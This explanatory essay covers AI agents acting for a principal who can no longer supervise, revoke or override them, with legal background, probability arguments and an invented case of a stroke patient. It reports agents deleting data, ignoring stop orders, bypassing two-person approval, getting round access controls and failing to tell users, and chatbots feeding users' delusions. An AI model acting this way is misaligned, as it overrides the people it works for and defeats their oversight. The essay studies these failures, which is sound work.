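# Delegated AI agents when the principal cannot supervise, revoke or override

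## What delegation is and what incapacity takes away

Delegation means handing a task to someone else along with enough authority to carry it out. People have long delegated to employees, brokers, lawyers and relatives. Many now also delegate to AI agents, which use a language model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank connection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting up work. Delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the result.

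An agent's principal is usually the person who started it. That person expects to be able to see roughly what the agent does, withdraw its access if it misbehaves, and overrule its bad decisions. A stroke, dementia, death, imprisonment or a lost key can take away these abilities, but none of them switches the agent off.

### Principals, agents and permission

The party who delegates is the principal and the party who acts is the agent. Both terms come from law, where control is central to the relationship. *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, defines an agent as a person who performs services for another and is subject to the other's control or right to control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, has a similar definition but also requires both parties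 to consent.

A program cannot consent to anything, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not agents in the legal sense. For now, the law treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt still uses the vocabulary of agency to analyze them because they raise the same problems. An agent has information its principal lacks and discretion over how to act on it.

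Authority is what the agent has permission to do. Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys that let it do things. Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority depends on whether, when it acts, it reasonably believes the principal wants it to do so. A bank's server checks only the credential, so an agent's credentials can still work after its authority has ended, just as a dismissed employee's keycard may still open the door. Under the scheme in *Delegation Rights* (2026), withdrawing an agent's authority should also invalidate its active credentials and halt any pending automated action.

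Revoking an agent's authority is separate from stopping the software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal, who holds a revocable mandate over the agent, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Often the principal is a customer and the owner is a vendor. If the customer falls into a coma, the vendor can still shut the agent down but has no particular reason to know that it should.

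### Noticing, revoking, overriding

The principal's control consists of three powers. Noticing means learning what the agent has done, or is about to do, and recognising when it is wrong. Revoking means ending the agent's authority or credentials early. Overriding means stopping or reversing one decision while leaving the agent's authority in place.

Noticing comes first because the other two depend on it. Tomašev and colleagues list continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, all of which are useless unless someone reads and understands the output. Overriding is also limited because some acts, such as sending an email, executing a trade or erasing a database, cannot be reversed the way a draft email can be deleted.

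The design in *Mandato* (2026) shows how much even a careful system depends on the principal. Software checks each action the agent attempts against digitally signed grants of authority. It allows actions that a grant marks as automatic, asks for confirmation when a grant requires it, and refuses everything else. The principal or someone in a supervising role can revoke a grant by signing a revocation. If the principal is incapacitated and nobody holds the supervising role, automatic actions continue until the grant expires or its quota runs out, requests for confirmation pile up, and no one signs a revocation. The software refuses to act when its list of revocations is too old, which guards against a broken connection. But an up-to-date list with no revocations doesn't show whether the principal is content or unconscious.

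Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, from real authority, the capacity to do so. A principal in intensive care may keep full formal authority but have no real authority.

### Why instructions need someone behind them

A principal who could write perfect instructions would need none of these powers. Economists call such instructions a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can routinely write one for an AI system, for much the same reasons that nobody can write one for a person. People do not foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and effort. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly, and courts could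 not verify others. Even an agreement that looks complete has gaps. The paper's example is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, which does not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Parties to a contract may deliberately leave a term open because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate it or leave it for a third party, such as a court, to settle. Many everyday instructions to an AI agent are similarly incomplete. A user who types "pay the usual bills" has not decided what should happen if one of them doubles, and doesn't need to yet, because they expect to be around to decide if that happens.

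Law and custom fill gaps in a human agent's contract by adding implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a case from earlier safety research, in which a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk round the vase, because knocking it over would break an implied term, and the mover would lose money or reputation, or feel guilty.

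*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, takes the argument a step further than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did. In its account, the principal's continued presence fills the gaps because oversight detects drift, correction repairs it, and law and custom absorb what both miss. This seems to overstate the principal's role in the vase example. Custom settles that case, and training on human writing probably gives a current language model enough knowledge of custom to go around a vase. But the account is right about gaps that depend on one person's wishes. No general norm settles whether a particular woman would rather sell shares in a bad month or borrow from her sister, so she has to say which she prefers. Instructions that rely on her being available to say so will work less well in her absence than instructions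 she wrote with absence in mind.

Sanctions also protect the principal less when the agent is an AI. A human agent who exploits an employer's illness risks a lawsuit, but Kolt finds it unclear how a fine or social disapproval could work against an AI agent.

### Four ways to lose control

"Incapacity" here means any state in which the principal cannot supervise, revoke or override the agent. This is broader than the medical or legal sense, and includes a healthy person held in a cell without a telephone. Four conditions produce incapacity, and they remove different powers.

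| Condition | Noticing | Revoking and overriding | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence: coma, detention, no connection | Gone, or reduced to scraps of news | Gone | Often, at an unknown date |
| Impaired judgement with access intact: dementia, delirium | Unreliable | The controls work, but the principal may misuse them | Delirium often does; dementia progresses |
| Death | Gone | Gone, unless somebody else holds them | No |
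| Loss of the means of control: a lost key, a dissolved organisation | Intact after a lost key; gone if no members remain active | Gone | Only if someone can restore access |

Absence is the simplest of these, because the principal sends nothing at all. Impaired judgement is harder, because the principal goes on logging in, approving payments and giving orders. *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) matched American credit records to Medicare data for nearly half a million people who were later diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and for about two million who never were. Those later diagnosed were more likely to miss payments in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. One year before, the probability was 19.5 percent, or 1.5 percentage points, above baseline. This implies a rise from a little under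 8 percent to a little over 9, so most people at that stage were still paying on time. An observer could not have identified the affected people from a missed payment alone. The affected people could not be relied on to report the problem either, since the paper cites earlier work in which older people often underestimated their own decline. The data show that a principal can keep every password for years while their judgement weakens, though they run only from 2000 to 2017 and contain no AI agents.

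Death permanently ends a principal's ability to supervise, revoke or override an agent, but other people may not notice that it has happened. CNN's *Mummified woman's auto payments hid her death for six years* (2014) describes a woman in Pontiac, Michigan, whose bank account kept paying her bills after she died at home. Neighbours knew that she travelled a lot, and one of them mowed her lawn. When the account ran out of money, the bank foreclosed on the house, and a worker it sent to repair the roof found her body. The bills were paid by automatic payments of a kind that millions of people use, without any AI. An AI agent that also answered her mail would have made her death even harder to notice.

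Someone who loses a key may be well and able to watch everything the agent does. Hu and Fangting are mainly concerned with agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can switch off. An agent there can hold its own funds and pay for its own computing. Some run inside sealed hardware that hides their keys even from whoever deployed them. If the owner loses their own key, no one can issue another. The principal may also be an organisation governed by its members' votes, and the members may stop voting. Nothing on the ledger marks the change in either case. Hu and Fangting's long-range scenario, in which abandoned agents drift and multiply for decades, is deliberately fictional, but it starts from real projects such as Spore.fun, which they cite. It launched in 2024, and its agents hold their own wallets.

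Real cases can also move between rows of the table. Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time", and the impairment may be permanent or temporary. The official notes to the Act explain that capacity can be partial or fluctuate, and that someone may lack it for one matter but have it for another. Coventry City Council's guidance on the Act also ties capacity to particular decisions at particular times, and lists stroke and brain injury among the possible causes of incapacity. A principal may be able to choose a meal but not to rebalance a portfolio, or may have capacity on Monday and be confused by Thursday. A single "capable" or "incapable" setting represents this variation poorly, whatever test of capacity determines it.

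### An invented case

The sections ahead use an invented case as a running example. Margaret is 71 and lives alone in a rented flat. Her AI agent pays her rent, utilities and insurance from her current account. It also manages a portfolio of about $60,000, and may sell holdings to top up the account when the balance runs low. It answers routine mail in her name and sets aside anything unusual for her to read. Her instructions fill one page, and she checks on the agent most evenings.

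Margaret has a stroke and spends six weeks in hospital, where the agent cannot reach her through any channel it uses. Its credentials still work. The rent falls due twice. The landlord writes to offer a new lease at a higher rent, with a deadline for reply. Her insurer asks whether the flat will stand empty for more than thirty days. Share prices fall just as the current account needs topping up. Someone claiming to be her nephew writes to ask for $10,000. Her page of instructions covers the rent and, more or less, the share sale.

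In the seventh week Margaret comes home and logs in. She speaks well and remembers most things, but her judgement is impaired. She tells the agent to send the nephew his money and to stop bothering her with questions. After six weeks with no principal to consult, the agent has one who uses the proper channel and the correct password, but some of her orders are ones she would have refused to give two months earlier.

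### Two errors

Freezing the agent as soon as Margaret drops out of contact would stop her rent and insurance premiums as well as the $10,000. She would come home to rent arrears and no insurance, after an illness that made her need both the flat and the policy.

Some insurance laws already address missed payments caused by incapacity, with no AI agent involved. Under chapter 1106 of the Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code*, an insurer must reinstate certain life policies that lapsed because mental incapacity led the policyholder to miss payments unintentionally. The insurer may charge the missed premiums plus interest of up to six percent a year, but may not require new evidence of health. The policy must have run for at least five years without a default, a physician must diagnose the incapacity, and someone must file the request and the proof within a year of the lapse. A long-term care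 insurance rule published by Virginia's Legislative Information System allows five months. The Texas chapter would not help Margaret if she had bought a life policy three years ago. Rules like these repair some of the damage from missed payments, but only for people who have someone to file for them.

Even a simple machine can injure people if nobody stops it in time or if someone stops it needlessly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure riders, and abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that operators feared. Perez concludes that designers and lawmakers must weigh together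 the risks of stopping too little and stopping too much.

For an agent without a working principal, the two errors are unwanted action, where the agent does something the principal would have stopped, and unwanted inaction, where it leaves undone something the principal would have wanted. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let *q* be the chance that the principal, if able, would have stopped a given act. Let *H* be the harm if the agent goes ahead with an act the principal would have stopped, and *B* the harm if it holds back from one the principal wanted. Going ahead does less expected harm when

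*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *B*.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that there is about a 1 percent chance Margaret would object to paying her rent, that a mistaken payment would cost $1,500, and that a missed one would cost $4,000 in fees and legal trouble. The expected harm is $15 from paying and $3,960 from withholding, so the agent should pay. For the supposed nephew, suppose the chance that she would object is 50 percent, a fraud would take $10,000, and making a real nephew wait would cost $1,000. The expected harm is $5,000 from sending the money and $500 from holding it back, so the same agent should refuse to send it.

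Incapacity makes both kinds of harm larger. *H* grows because nobody catches a mistaken payment while the bank can still recall it, and *B* grows because nobody sees the landlord's reminder and pays by hand. Incapacity also removes the easiest way to deal with a doubtful *q*, which is to ask. An agent in doubt would ordinarily message Margaret and wait until evening. With Margaret in hospital, the message goes unread, and the agent's default for when it gets no answer effectively decides what happens.

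## How noticing, revoking and overriding fail

People who build systems for AI agents expect the principal to be offline some of the time. Much of the reason for using an agent is not having to watch it. But the usual designs depend on the principal coming back, seeing what happened and changing it.

### Revocation in current designs

A calendar app that reads someone's flight bookings from an airline typically does so through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one online service use another on a person's behalf. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth and a related identity standard to agents. They note that OAuth has to let access continue after the user goes offline. A server that follows the standard will therefore accept the same token, a kind of digital pass, whether the user is temporarily away or incapacitated.

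Their scheme uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and can list what the agent may do. It should also carry conditions on its validity, "such as expiration time or revocation endpoints". These are only examples, so a token with an expiry date but no means of revocation would fit the description. An expiry date is more useful than revocation when the user is incapacitated, because it takes effect without them.

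*Delegation Rights* is stricter. It defines the right to use an agent inside one's own online accounts as revocable, meaning the user "must be able to terminate proxy access". It also proposes a certification scheme under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could refuse one that the user had no way to revoke. Read literally, the definition would end Margaret's right to use her agent on the day of her stroke, because she could no longer terminate its access. Certification probably wouldn't detect this, because it concerns the agent's properties, and her agent would still have a working revocation control even though nobody was using it.

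*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes mechanisms that track withdrawn permissions to check whether an agent's authority is still valid. One of them, VERA, lets an agent authorised by several people keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid. That makes sense for an agent that serves a whole office. But if a couple have each authorised a household agent and the husband dies, his widow's revocation alone would leave his authorisation in force.

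### Where each power breaks

For Margaret to notice a bad payment, software has to record it and send an alert, the alert has to reach her phone, and she has to read it and see what is wrong. After her stroke, alerts still reach her phone, but she cannot read them. In the seventh week she can read them again, but may not recognise the problem.

Published designs deal better with recording actions than with stopping or repairing them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. There was clear evidence of monitoring or action records in 37. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint, meaning a pause or review before a consequential action, and only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong one. Another 40 partially described checkpoints, and another 38 partially described recovery. A general promise of human review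 counted as partial unless the document made clear when the review happened and for which actions.

The counts don't show how common the controls are, because one person did the main coding, the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, and a system may have controls that its public documents leave out. They do suggest that someone who read such documents to find out what would happen in her absence would mostly learn that the system keeps a log. A log would not have stopped any of the six weeks of payments, though it could help Margaret's family reconstruct them.

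An unconscious principal cannot decide to revoke an agent's credentials, so they stay valid until they expire or somebody else withdraws them. A principal who can act may have only one chance, such as a lucid hour or a single phone call from a detention centre, and the revocation can still fail. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller who cancels a task, revokes the token that started it and sees that the program has exited. But the agent had already made a reservation with an outside provider and put a message in a queue, and a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. Other credentials that the agent obtained with the original token may also remain valid.

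In their remedy, a central record retires the agent's authority, and each outside provider then installs a barrier against new actions that depend on it. The system reports that the old authority can have no further effect, that it still can, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. It never counts a provider's failure to respond as success. In their tests, which used no real providers, the barriers blocked a late action that got through in all three runs without them. The result remains unknown if a provider offers no way to check or block its pending work, and somebody still has to start the procedure. Everyday stop controls also have gaps. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts did not reliably stop actions in any of six widely used open-source agent frameworks.

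Overriding often relies on an approval prompt, where the agent pauses and asks before taking an action it may not take alone. South and colleagues suggest that a system could ask about anything the user has neither explicitly approved nor explicitly forbidden. A user who answers the prompts then doesn't have to write a rule for every case. In Margaret's absence, the new lease, the insurer's question and the nephew's request all wait because she has neither explicitly approved nor explicitly forbidden them. Waiting is the right response to the nephew, but she may lose the flat if the lease waits too.

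People also answer prompts without understanding them. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which users who see too many requests grant them without proper review. They also propose that a language model translate a user's plain-language limits into strict access rules for the user to approve, and they acknowledge that the user may miss errors in the translation. A healthy user who approves a faulty rule may discover the mistake later from an odd payment. Instructions also go out of date as circumstances change, and nobody revises Margaret's for six weeks.

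### One person, one phone

For a private user, alerts, approval prompts and revocation may all depend on one phone and on the one person who can unlock it. A single event could then disable all three safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that noticing, revoking and overriding each have a 5 percent chance of failing in a given week for a reason of their own, such as a missed notification or a forgotten password. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the owner falls seriously ill or loses the phone, which disables all three, the total rises to just over 1 percent, about 80 times as high. Another alert on the same phone would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause. A second person with their own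 device and credentials would help much more.

The agent can also be part of the shared failure. Margaret's agent manages her mailbox, so if her bank emails a warning about a strange transfer, the agent sets it aside for her to read.

Even a healthy expert may be unable to stop an agent from a phone. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how, on 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her real email account. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages and kept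 going after Yue told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards, describing how she had run to the computer that hosted it.

The account comes from a blog that relied on her posts, and the explanation about memory is an inference. But her own words show that she noticed in time, that her order to stop failed, and that she had to reach the machine in person. Margaret could do none of this from a hospital bed. If Margaret's agent ran on a vendor's servers, there would also be no machine at home for a neighbour to unplug.

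### When an impaired principal approves

Margaret herself gives the order in the seventh week to send the nephew $10,000, so the agent would not be obeying someone other than its owner. Before the order, the agent estimated a 50 percent chance that she would object, and on the figures used earlier it did not send the money. Her silence would not have changed that estimate. Her approval should change it only to the extent that it shows what she would want if her judgement were intact.

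Suppose that a capable Margaret approves 95 percent of the requests she really wants and, through carelessness, 2 percent of those she would refuse on reflection. Starting from even odds, her approval lowers the chance that she would object to

*q* = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 2 percent.

With the same $10,000 and $1,000 at stake as before, the expected harm is about $206 from sending the money and $979 from holding it back, so the agent should send it. But suppose that after the stroke she approves 90 percent of the requests she would once have refused. Then *q* is about 49 percent, and the expected harm is $4,865 from sending and $514 from holding back. Her approval now carries almost no information. An agent that treats it as a capable person's approval will send the money, even though it would have held the money back if she had never answered.

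An impaired approval also makes the mistake harder to challenge. A payment with no approval leaves a gap in the record that a relative or a court could ask about. Margaret's payment has the correct account, the correct device and a valid signature. South and colleagues want the user's signature to prevent forgery and to ensure that the user knowingly granted the agent its powers. A signature is good evidence against forgery but much weaker evidence that the signer understood what they were granting. South and colleagues' framework also lets other parties confirm an agent's authority automatically, so a bank that receives a valid token may have less reason to ring the user and ask.

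Her order to stop bothering her with questions may do more lasting damage, because it removes the prompts that could have caught the next mistake. Many healthy people tired of prompts would say the same thing, so the order alone does not show that anything is wrong. She might also lose patience and revoke the agent, which would stop the rent payments. Still, it would be wrong to discount everything she says. Her approval reveals little about the nephew, but it may be good evidence that she wants her newspaper delivered again.

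### How the controls perform with capable users

The researchers who have studied how agents behave and how much control people have over them did not observe incapacitated users. They used simulated users, staged errors, public documents and reported incidents, so their results describe the controls before incapacity weakens them further.

Whether a principal notices misbehaviour depends partly on what the agent reports. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell (2026) staged ordinary errors for agents, such as a missing file, a deleted web page, a refused permission or a request limit, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9 percent), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high in severity, such as searching through unrelated files, getting round access controls or emailing outsiders. In half of these cases, the agent did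 not report the behaviour to the user.

In one trial run, the researchers asked an agent to fetch a text file that did not exist from a colleague's website. The agent guessed other addresses, found the colleague's code repositories and read every text file in them. One file held a well-known AI safety test that included requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

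The 64.9 percent figure doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers chose the errors, gave several of the agents full access to their computing environment, and relied on language models for much of the classification. Their main model, GPT-5, is also no longer current. But errors of this kind probably become more common when a principal is incapacitated. For example, a bank card expires, a website requires a code from the principal's phone, or a password reset needs a click to confirm it. An agent that treats these as obstacles to get round may do harm, and nobody will read what it does report.

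Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures outside the laboratory by searching two public databases that together hold 3,754 records of AI incidents. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed the people using or encountering it, and sorted these into 12 kinds of failure. One covers agents that went beyond what users thought they had delegated. Others cover users who could not intervene in time, or whose attempt to intervene or take over failed. All 12 occurred both when users took part in every step and when the agent took the lead.

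In one of their cases, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The founder found out afterwards. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Both organisations had a control that should have prevented the action, and the people in charge were presumably well and at work.

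Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between the points where a user is involved. Incapacity can change that amount after deployment, though they treat it as something the deployer fixes in advance. Margaret set up her agent to work for about a day between checks, and her stroke stretched the interval to six weeks without anyone changing a setting. The databases also contain only publicly reported incidents, so a slow failure in the accounts of a person who is ill at home may never appear in them. The reports seldom record details such as approval requirements.

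*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, is the most direct measurement of agents exceeding their authority. The researchers built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish without them. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

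Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference, and agents that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. In matched tasks, agents overstepped 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent of the time when they met planted malicious instructions. The ordinary pressures included an old instruction that no longer applied, and a person without authority who presented an action as urgent or caring. Margaret's agent could meet both, the first in her page of instructions and the second in the nephew's letter.

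The team built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so 19.2 percent probably overstates how often an agent does so on an average errand. The test was lenient in other ways, because the team counted only violations it had specified beforehand and stopped each run after about five minutes, which leaves out any problems that build up over weeks.

The agents also had a principal who was always reachable, a simulated user who answered their questions and refused anything out of bounds. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0 percent of those, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. If asking kept them in bounds, a principal's incapacity would remove that protection. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that asking had this effect, and that they would need studies with real people, who may be unavailable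 or may tire of confirming things. Agents that ask may already be more careful. A reachable principal also achieves little if the agent doesn't ask. In roughly three quarters of the runs in which an agent overstepped, it had not consulted the user before finishing.

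## How a system can tell that the principal is incapacitated

A principal's failure to answer a question is evidence of incapacity, though usually weak. In October 2026 two AI agents tried to call the emergency services after their user, an AI researcher, fell ill and went to bed without telling them. NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) describes how the agents, which ran locally, searched files and sent more than 60 direct messages over six hours in the middle of the night.

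The researcher really was ill, so the agents' guess wasn't absurd. But people stop replying every night when they go to sleep, and a sleeping person misses sixty messages as easily as one, so the extra unanswered messages add hardly any evidence. Asking a housemate or neighbour a single question would have given the agents better evidence.

The table sets five kinds of signal against the four conditions that produce incapacity.

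| Signal | Absence | Impaired judgement | Death | Lost key or dissolved organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes, but it looks like a holiday | No | Yes, but it looks like a holiday | Sometimes, if members stop voting |
| Missed check-in | Yes | Only if the check-in tests understanding | Yes | Yes, if replying requires the key |
| Unusual behaviour | No | Weakly | No | No |
| Report from a named contact | Yes, if the contact knows | Often the earliest good sign | Yes | Yes; the owner of a lost key can report it |
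| Medical or court finding | Yes | Yes, for the decision and date examined | Yes, through a death record, though some are wrong | Not for a lost key |

### What silence is worth

Margaret looks in on her agent about four evenings in five, so one silent evening means very little. Five in a row look more serious. Suppose that, before anyone considers her activity, the chance that she is incapacitated is 1 in 10,000. A capable Margaret is silent on any given day with probability 0.2, and an incapacitated Margaret is always silent. If the silent days of a capable Margaret are independent of each other, five in a row have a probability of 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.00032. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then puts the chance of incapacity at

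0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00032) ≈ 24 percent.

Now add a 1 percent chance that she has gone somewhere without a connection and didn't mention it. Five silent days from a capable Margaret now have a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032, or about 0.0103, and the chance of incapacity falls to

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0103) ≈ 1 percent.

Once a trip is included as a possible explanation, the principal's habit of skipping one day in five hardly affects the estimate. A trip is a hundred times more likely than incapacity and explains the silence equally well, so the odds stay near a hundred to one in favor of a trip until the silence outlasts most trips. After ten silent days, the chance of incapacity is about 1 percent, whereas a calculation that left out the trip would put it at 99.9 percent. If one trip in a hundred lasts longer than two weeks, the odds become roughly even on the fifteenth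 day.

Rare innocent absences therefore have the largest effect on the result. A designer who measures ordinary quiet days carefully but forgets about holidays and broken phones will build an alarm that is wrong about 99 times in 100. Similarly, the neighbours of the Michigan woman whose automatic payments hid her death had a good explanation for not seeing her, because they knew she travelled a lot.

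Removing innocent explanations for silence helps more than counting more days. If Margaret had a button for "away until the 14th", and it cut her unannounced trips to 1 in 1,000, five silent days would imply about a 7 percent chance of incapacity instead of 1 percent. The chance also depends on how likely the principal was to fall ill in the first place. For somebody ten times as likely to fall ill as Margaret, five silent days would imply about 9 percent even without the button.

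### Check-ins

A check-in is a signal that the system expects from the principal at intervals, so a missed one is stronger evidence of incapacity than ordinary silence. Some check-ins are conversations. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes an AI bot that phones tens of thousands of older people every day, asks how they are, reminds them to take their medicines and analyses their answers. Margaret would not have answered such a call on the day after her stroke. In the seventh week, a call might also have revealed confusion that a button press would not.

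The reply to a check-in has to come from the principal, which can be hard to ensure. Margaret's agent answers her routine mail, so it might also answer an emailed check-in. Payments she scheduled months ago don't show that she is still able to act either. A check-in is more reliable if it arrives through a channel the agent cannot use and asks for something only she can supply. If it asks for a signature from her key, a failure may mean only that she has lost the key.

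A missed check-in can have more than one cause. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026), which proposes a design for agents that help coordinate care at home, describes a similar problem with medicine dispensers. If a dispenser records no dose, the patient may have missed it, or the device may have failed to record it. The paper also distinguishes between sending a message, getting an acknowledgement, and solving the problem. If a system marks the principal as "contacted" when a text reaches their phone, the record shows only that the phone received the text.

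### Behaviour that looks wrong

Impaired judgement is the hardest condition to detect because the principal keeps responding, so an alarm triggered by silence does not go off. In the seventh week Margaret logs in, passes every check-in and answers promptly. Some impaired people are more active than usual. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* cites a lawsuit against OpenAI over a chatbot that answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

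A system could instead compare what the principal does with what she used to do, but single acts are poor evidence. On the figures from Gresenz and colleagues, a missed payment is about 1.2 times as likely a year before a dementia diagnosis as it would otherwise be. If 3 percent of people Margaret's age are a year from such a diagnosis, one missed payment would raise her chance of being among them to about 3.6 percent. Even five missed payments would multiply the odds by less than 2.5, and that generously assumes they are independent. Slow decline is also hard to detect this way, because a system that keeps updating its baseline from the last few months will include the decline in that baseline.

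Margaret's $10,000 order is much more unusual than a missed payment because it is a sixth of her portfolio and goes to someone she has never paid. But she has just survived a stroke and may well have decided to be generous to her family.

The agent may also be a poor judge of the person it works for. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how chatbots can feed delusions by encouraging grandiose or paranoid ideas. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, told ChatGPT he was worried that he was delusional, and that the logs show it carried on regardless. His statement was a stronger signal than any spending pattern. An agent with a bank connection might respond differently from these chatbots, but the cases are a reason not to make the agent the only detector.

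A sequence of signals can be more informative than any one of them. Michigan Public (2026) mentions a person who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was then involuntarily hospitalized for three weeks. Strange activity followed by sudden silence fits an emergency better than a holiday. A system that resets its assessment every day would miss the connection between the two.

### Reports from people who know the principal

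People nearby often have better evidence of incapacity than the principal's own report. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a first-person account, describes a breakdown in December 2024 during which the writer felt enlightened and would have said things were going wonderfully. Friends who received paranoid texts and bizarre group messages started calling, and a roommate and a friend got the writer to hospital.

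A report from someone the principal named in advance could be much stronger evidence of incapacity than the principal's silence. Suppose Margaret has been silent for five days and the system texts her neighbour, whom she named. If Margaret is incapacitated, there is a 60 percent chance that the neighbour knows and replies that she is in hospital. If she is merely away, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same reply through error or malice. The reply would raise the probability of incapacity from 1 percent to about 85 percent, which no number of further messages to Margaret could do.

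A contact's report that the principal is incapacitated is only reliable if the contact is honest, and a false report is an obvious way to get at the principal's money. For example, someone posing as the principal's nephew could write that his aunt is in hospital and needs him to take over, and the part about the hospital could be true. The system should therefore check a report through a channel that the person reporting does not control, such as by calling the hospital on its published number.

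Medda and Gong's rule for family carers seems right here. A carer's report can open a review, but it cannot by itself change anyone's permissions or prove a medical condition. In their tests, their design handled all 18 simulated care episodes as required, while one simpler design handled two and another handled one. They based the episodes on requirements they wrote themselves and used no patient data. The result is good evidence that software can enforce such a rule, but it does not yet show that patients do better under it.

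### What counts as incapacity in law

Legal tests of capacity apply to a particular decision at a particular time, so they are more precise than any of the signals above and harder to automate. Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone applying the Act to assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes otherwise. An unwise decision alone does not establish incapacity, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed.

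To have capacity under section 3, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision by some means. A person who loses any one of these abilities lacks capacity. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Retaining it for a short time can be enough.

To pass the test for the $10,000 decision, Margaret must be able to understand that the money would come from savings that top up her rent account, remember that while she decides, and weigh it against her wish to help a relative. She might be unable to weigh it even though she speaks fluently, while another stroke patient who can hardly speak might pass by pointing at a card.

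An agent could ask the principal questions of this kind before making a large payment. Her answers might be a good reason to call somebody, but they would not establish that she lacks capacity, partly because the inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. For example, a person may refuse to explain herself to a program because she is annoyed with it.

Because of the same requirement about cause, the Act does not cover detention or lost keys. A court decides disputes about capacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether incapacity is more likely than not. People acting informally in connection with someone's care need only take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity, and then reasonably believe that they do. A daughter at a bedside can apply the second standard, but it is unclear what would count as reasonable belief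 for a program with a log of missed messages.

### Certificates

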